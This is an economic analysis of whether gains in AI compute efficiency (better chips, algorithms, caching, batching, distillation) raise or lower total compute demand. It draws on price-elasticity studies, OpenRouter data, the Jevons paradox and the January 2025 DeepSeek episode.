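A developer that can't raise the money for more chips can try to get more work out of the ones it has. Developers have done this so well that some AI tasks cost less than a tenth of what they cost a year earlier, yet they keep spending more on compute. Greater efficiency reduces the compute each task needs, but it also makes more tasks worth paying for. Total compute use falls only if the extra tasks use less compute than efficiency saves on existing tasks.

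### Better chips, algorithms and serving

Computing performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year, according to Epoch AI. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did at launch in 2016, but it is roughly 200 times as powerful, so it does about 37 times as much work per dollar.

Better algorithms and training data reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold reduction each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Published estimates for the first stage of training range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, mainly because developers rarely reveal how much compute they used. Dario Amodei's 2025 guess, quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, was about fourfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might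 Actually be 60× per Year* estimates about sixtyfold, based only on the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute.

If efficiency improved tenfold every year, it would have improved about a millionfold between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later, though the two models have fairly similar designs. Epoch AI thinks much of the improvement came from better training data and from a few design changes that help large training runs more than small ones.

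Developers also use distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's ability with 3% of its training compute. Some estimates of algorithmic progress include distilled models and others don't, so it is hard to measure how much distillation alone contributes each year.

Caching saves compute after training by storing the results of processing text a model has already read. *AI inference pricing is more volatile than most people realize*, a forum post by the makers of a price index, puts the average discount on cached text at 66%, though only about one price listing in five offers one. Caching helps agents most because they reread so much. SemiAnalysis reports that more than 95% of the text coding agents read is already in the cache. With a 90% discount on that text, the average input token costs about 15%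 of the full price.

Batching means working on many users' requests at once. To produce each word, a chip has to fetch the model's stored numbers from memory, and one fetch can serve every request in the batch. Suppose a fetch takes 10 units of chip time and each request adds 1. A request handled alone takes 11 units, while a batch of 32 takes 42, or about 1.3 per request. Larger batches usually make each user wait longer, which limits how large developers can make them.

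The best recent measure of serving efficiency reflects the combined effect of these techniques. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity for agent work had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work, probably because newer chips suit agents better and the software has improved.

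### How fast token prices have fallen

Token prices reflect all of these savings, as well as changes in sellers' profits. Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of matching an older model's test score fell between April 2023 and March 2025. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year, and the prices of matching other scores fell by factors of 9 to 900 a year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

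Three studies draw on data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers send requests to hundreds of models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the lowest price for a model in GPT-4's class fell about 1,000-fold in two years. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) followed the marketplace until October 2026 and adjusted prices for each model's capability, speed and other features. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimated that the price of economy models halves every 1.1 years.

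| Price measured | Fall per year |
|---|---|
| Cheapest model that matches GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions (Epoch AI) | 40-fold |
| Cheapest model in GPT-4's class (Demirer and colleagues) | about 32-fold |
| Price adjusted for capability and other features (Zhang and colleagues) | 3.4-fold |
| Economy models (Du) | 1.9-fold |
| Average price that buyers paid per token (Zhang and colleagues) | 1.2-fold |

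The largest price declines apply to customers who still want 2023's level of quality and always switch to the cheapest seller, but few customers do this. Developers seldom cut the price of a model already on sale, and Demirer and colleagues found that closed models changed price in only 1.8% of weeks. Customers move to newer models instead. During 2025, the average price per million input tokens on OpenRouter stayed near $1, while the capability score of the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44.

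Token prices can also fall without a reduction in compute per token. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls fivefold to tenfold each year. Only about threefold of that comes from algorithms, and the rest from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

### The rebound condition

When a saving leads to extra use, economists call the extra use a rebound. Let c be the compute needed for each unit of output and suppose the price of output moves in step with c. If demand has a constant price elasticity ε, the quantity that customers buy is proportional to c^(−ε). Total compute is the quantity multiplied by c, so it is proportional to c^(1 − ε). If c falls by a factor k,

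total compute after ÷ total compute before = k^(ε − 1)

Total compute rises if ε is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. The table shows the effect of a tenfold saving. The last column assumes the seller keeps part of the saving, so the price falls only 3.2-fold.

| Elasticity (ε) | Output used | Total compute | Total compute if the price falls 3.2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times | 0.18 times |
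| 1 | 10 times | 1 (no change) | 0.32 times |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times | 0.56 times |

In the last column, total compute falls even at an elasticity of 1.5. That matters for AI because developers often keep prices steady. Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price, so any compute it saved per token did not lower the price for customers.

When the saving comes from better algorithms, the formula gives the change in chip-hours. Better chips cost more each, so for them it is safer to define k as the gain in work per dollar, and the formula then gives the change in spending.

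### What studies of price elasticity found

Demirer and colleagues estimated elasticity from the prices that different companies charge for running open-weight models. Each of their 32,539 observations covered one company and one model on one day.

| What the estimate compares | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| All models on the same day | 0.55 |
| Companies running the same model | 1.08 |
| The same, also allowing for lasting differences between companies | 1.11 |

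The 0.55 figure is misleading because better models cost more and also attract more customers, which hides part of the effect of price. The other two figures compare sellers of an identical model. The margin of error around 1.11 runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so the true value could be above or below 1.

Even an elasticity of 1.11 between sellers would mean a much smaller one for the whole market. Suppose ten equal companies run a model, and one cuts its price by 10% and sells 11% more, with nine tenths of the extra sales coming from its rivals' customers. If all ten cut their prices by 10%, none would gain customers from a rival, and total use would rise by about 1.1%, an elasticity of 0.11. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper sellers automatically, which accounts for part of the measured response.

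Demirer and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against a rebound large enough to raise total compute in the short run. They don't rule out a larger effect over several years, because companies take time to decide how to use AI and don't change those plans in response to daily price changes.

Other estimates are similar. Zhang and colleagues found an elasticity of about 0.7 for the typical model version, though this could be too low if expensive models have advantages that benchmarks don't measure. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, the blogger whoisnnamdi calculated an elasticity of almost exactly 1 from OpenRouter data. In *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, Hull and Sattath (2026) collected estimates for ordinary cloud computing. The last column of the table applies the rebound formula as if each estimate described the whole market.

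| Market | Elasticity | Total compute after a tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's cloud, 2013 | 1.2 | 1.6 times |
| Companies running the same AI model | 1.11 | 1.3 times |
| Cloud rentals, recent study | 0.63–0.94 | 0.43–0.87 times |
| AI model versions on OpenRouter | 0.7 | 0.50 times |
| Cloud rentals at spot and on-demand prices | 0.5 | 0.32 times |

None of these studies measures the long-run elasticity of the whole AI market, which is the number the formula needs.

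### Is this the Jevons paradox?

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. People in the AI industry often treat this idea, known as the Jevons paradox, as a rule that efficiency always raises demand. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), for example, applies it to AI tokens and describes an "explosion of demand" after DeepSeek released a cheap model, but gives no measurement of the effect.

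The paradox requires an elasticity above 1, which the short-run estimates give little reason to expect across the whole market. Data centres are also a well-known counterexample. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reports that the world's data centres did 550% more computing in 2018 than in 2010 but used only about 6% more electricity, so energy per calculation fell about sixfold. Even if this saving had caused all of the extra computing, the elasticity would have been only about 1.03. Video streaming and cloud services also grew for other reasons, so the response to the saving was probably smaller.

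Wiesner and colleagues do not expect that pattern to continue. They think earlier waves of computing slowed once people had as much as they wanted, whereas models that reason step by step can keep using extra compute to produce better answers. If so, people would spend every saving on deeper reasoning. But this argument is based on how the models work, not on measurements of what customers would pay for, and someone who already gets a correct answer has no reason to buy a longer calculation.

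### How savings turn into more use

Customers can spend the savings from greater efficiency on better results for the same tasks. Suppose an agent fixes a software bug on 40% of its attempts, and automatic tests show whether a fix works. If the price of an attempt falls by two thirds, the customer can buy three attempts for the old price of one, and the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 78%. The customer has the same number of tasks and the same bill, but the agent uses three times as many tokens.

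Something like this has happened with coding agents. Zhang and colleagues found that the average request grew from 41,000 tokens to 118,000. With that increase, cutting the price per token by about two thirds would leave the cost of a request roughly unchanged. An agent can also take 20 to 100 turns to finish a task, according to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, which summarizes a talk by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

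Lower prices can also create new uses. If a company gains one cent from having a model read an old invoice, it will have none of them read at three cents each and all of them read at 0.8 cents. Demand can therefore respond very little to one price cut and a great deal to the next. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how cheaper tokens bring in work that was not worth running before.

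Demirer and colleagues give some evidence of this from two models released in February 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, mostly replaced its predecessor, whose use fell almost as much as the new model's rose. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was less capable but fast and cheap, and total use on OpenRouter grew as its use grew. The comparison covers only 20 days on either side of each release, and something else could have brought in new customers during that time.

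Developers also put savings into larger training runs. The compute used to train the leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, although the compute needed to reach a given ability has fallen severalfold each year. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the combined effect was like increasing training compute fifteenfold a year.

Competition between developers helps explain why they don't simply keep the savings from greater efficiency. In the simple contest model, each firm's spending depends only on the size of the prize and the number of rivals, so greater efficiency doesn't change it. If every firm can train a given model for a tenth of the cost, each still spends the same amount and trains a more capable one, because a firm that cut its budget would fall behind its rivals.

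Some discoveries help most in large training runs, which gives developers another reason to train at larger scale. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in a small training run and 26 times less in a run about thirty times larger. Both runs were tiny by modern standards, so the gain at full scale is uncertain.

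Greater efficiency can reduce the compute needed for a single training run. According to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model. The analysis predicted that training compute would probably rise again with GPT-6. Even so, OpenAI's total compute roughly tripled during 2025.

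### Cheaper compute or better models?

Cheaper AI and better AI both raise demand, but only growth from lower prices is a rebound. The two effects are hard to separate because developers usually use efficiency savings to offer a better model at a similar price.

OpenRouter's figures allow a rough estimate of how much lower prices have contributed to growth in use. The marketplace handled 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion in October 2026, almost 14,000 times as many. Prices adjusted for capability fell by 71% a year, or about 27-fold over that time. That would have raised use tenfold with an elasticity of 0.7, or 38-fold with an elasticity of 1.1. Other factors must therefore have multiplied use at least 360 times.

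Even this overstates the effect of lower prices, because a better model at the same price counts as a price cut in the 71% figure. The average price buyers paid fell by only 17% a year. OpenRouter also became more popular, but Zhang and colleagues found that its token volume grew no faster than Google's.

Sales of chips point the same way. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, and work per dollar by about 1.5-fold, so spending on the chips has risen by nearly 70% a year. That is close to the 64% by which the four biggest cloud and internet companies raised their capital spending in 2025. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, each dollar would produce about 4.5 times as much output. For lower prices alone to explain the rise in spending,

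4.5^(ε − 1) = 1.7

which gives an elasticity of about 1.35. This is higher than any of the estimates in the table and well above what those for competing sellers imply for the whole market. A long-run elasticity of 1.35 is possible, but it is simpler to suppose that better models and new uses caused much of the growth.

Buyers also respond much more to capability than to price when they choose between models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a large improvement in capability (one standard deviation across the models on sale) multiplies a version's share of use by about fifteen, and that a developer would have to cut its price about fiftyfold to get the same increase. These estimates measure how buyers choose between models, so they are only indirect evidence of how much total use grows when models improve.

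Forecasts of compute demand depend on why it grows. If it grows mainly because models improve, a year in which models got cheaper but no better would add much less demand than recent years have. If it grows mainly because tokens get cheaper, demand should stay strong even when capabilities improve more slowly.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, gave investors a sudden reason to ask whether efficiency would reduce demand for chips. It released V3 in late December 2024 and R1, which reasons step by step before answering, on 20 January 2025. Anyone could download either model. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, its comparable model.

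DeepSeek's technical report for V3 put the training cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU-hour. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules. OpenAI's final run for GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million under the assumptions used earlier.

The $5.576 million covered only that final run. According to DeepSeek's report, it excluded salaries and earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also excluded the cost of buying the chips, since DeepSeek priced them as if it had rented them by the hour. SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. DeepSeek later put the cost of the extra training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000, excluding the cost of V3. Final runs are a small part of research compute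 at American developers too, so a fair comparison would be between final runs.

Many investors compared the $5.576 million with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing about $590 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company until then. Investors who sold were in effect betting on an elasticity below 1. That week Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, took the opposite view and posted "Jevons paradox strikes again!" Microsoft was one of the largest buyers of chips, so it had a reason to defend its spending.

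Microsoft and Meta kept their spending plans, and in early February Alphabet and Amazon announced large increases. Zhang and colleagues put the four largest American cloud providers' plans for 2025 at about $325 billion. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta went on to spend about $410 billion. Reuters reported in February that the Chinese companies Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had increased their orders for Nvidia's H20, another chip for the Chinese market, to run DeepSeek's models. Nvidia's shares had recovered the whole loss by the end of June.

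Customers adopted the cheap models quickly. DeepSeek's share of the tokens on OpenRouter peaked at 20% in mid-2025. But rival developers hardly changed their list prices in the eight weeks after R1 came out, according to Zhang and colleagues, so only customers who switched got the full saving.

This is weaker evidence for a rebound than it may seem. The American companies had made many of their plans before R1 appeared, and they had other reasons to keep building, including their rivals' budgets. One-year rents for an H100 were slightly lower in the second quarter of 2025 than in the last quarter of 2024, which doesn't suggest a sudden rush for chips. The Chinese orders are the clearest case of a cheaper model leading directly to more chip purchases.

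### When efficiency would cut demand

Greater efficiency reduces compute use where customers already have as much AI as they want. A company that has translated all its documents won't translate them again just because the price has fallen. Some uses may be close to that point. Demirer and colleagues found that in late 2025 people used much less capable models for translation than for programming, with average scores of 0.32 and 0.51. Zhang and colleagues found that buyers cared far less about capability for trivia questions than for programming.

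The total depends on how much compute goes to such uses. Suppose a share w goes to nearly saturated uses with an elasticity of 0.2, and the rest goes to growing uses with an elasticity of 1.2. After a tenfold saving,

total compute after ÷ total compute before = 0.16 × w + 1.58 × (1 − w)

Total compute falls if w is above 41%. About half of the tokens on OpenRouter go to programming, where demand has been growing quickly, so the market as a whole does not look saturated yet. That could change if agents come to do most of the programming that companies will pay for.

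Demand for compute could also fall if cheap models became good enough for most work. In December 2025, nine out of ten tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored about 0.6 or less, although the best model scored above 0.7. If half of all tokens moved to models that needed a tenth of the compute, total compute would fall by 45%, and customers would have to use 1.8 times as many tokens to make up the difference. Epoch AI expects a shortage of compute to push everyday users toward such models, and thinks small models will soon match today's best ones. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models are about 90% cheaper than closed models of similar capability, which makes them an obvious choice for these users. Yet their share of tokens fell from 45% in August 2025 to 25% in December, so a lower price alone was not enough to attract most buyers.

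Developers would use efficiency gains differently if they ran short of money. While investors keep funding it, a developer that halves the cost of serving customers can use the spare chips to train a larger model. If the funding stopped, it could instead serve its customers with fewer chips and let some rental contracts end. Developers with take-or-pay contracts would save little until those contracts ran out.

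When chips are scarce, efficiency affects rents before it affects the number of chips in use. In the earlier example, a 10% shortage raised rents by about 40%. Software that got 10% more work out of every chip could end that shortage if customers wanted no more output than before. Every chip would stay busy, but rents would fall back and cloud companies would order fewer new chips.
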